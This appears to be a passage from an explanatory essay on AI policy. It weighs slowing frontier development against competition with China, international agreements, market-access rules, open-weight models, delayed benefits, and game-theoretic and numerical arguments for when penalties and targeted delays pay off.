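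Opponents of pacing usually worry about China. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a 90-day wait set the Americans back a full three months with every generation, and Chinese developers didn't slow down, that lead would be gone after two to four generations. The real loss should be smaller, because other work can continue during the wait. Some Chinese developers may also depend on American progress. Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer that relies on distillation slows down when the models it copies improve more slowly.

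The first reactions from China were hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development". Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Amodei thinks an international speed limit on self-improvement is just at the edge of what is possible. He compares it to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet missiles. He has also welcomed a more modest step, a hotline through which the American and Chinese governments can report AI incidents. The hotline could make each side's accidents more visible to the other, though it doesn't limit how fast either side moves.

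Governments can influence some foreign developers by setting rules for access to their markets. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put models on the European market, wherever they are based, so a foreign developer that ignores it risks losing European sales. This works only on developers that want to sell there, and it won't stop a government that wants the technology for its army.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to regulate. A regulator can order a company to stop offering a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have already made. Any checks therefore have to come before release, and the company has to consider what users could do after removing the safeguards. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Requiring a pre-release test for the most dangerous capabilities wouldn't be a ban, but the requirement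 wouldn't apply to developers in countries that haven't adopted it.

### When slowing down does harm

Rules that slow AI development also delay useful work. Amodei supports such rules, but he is also among the people who expect the most from AI. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a rule delays a treatment by three months, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived.

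Whether penalties are worth the cost of enforcing them depends on the game. If safety work helps a product enough that being careful is already the dominant strategy, a fine for accelerating changes no decisions, and the inspections are a waste. In a coordination game, companies need evidence about each other more than they need fines, so evaluators may be enough. Han and colleagues found conditions in which regulators should encourage faster development, though they counted only the developers' payoffs. Penalties are most useful in a prisoner's dilemma. They are also useful in a deadlock, but companies will oppose them there because both would rather race.

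A rule that applies to too many models can do more harm than it prevents. Suppose a developer plans ten releases, one of which would do 200 units of harm if it came out early, and nobody can tell in advance which one. Delaying all ten is worthwhile only if each delay does less than 20 units of harm to society. If a capability test can narrow the candidates to three, delaying those three is worthwhile as long as each delay does less than about 67 units of harm. Better tests therefore make it reasonable to require longer delays, because fewer harmless models are delayed.
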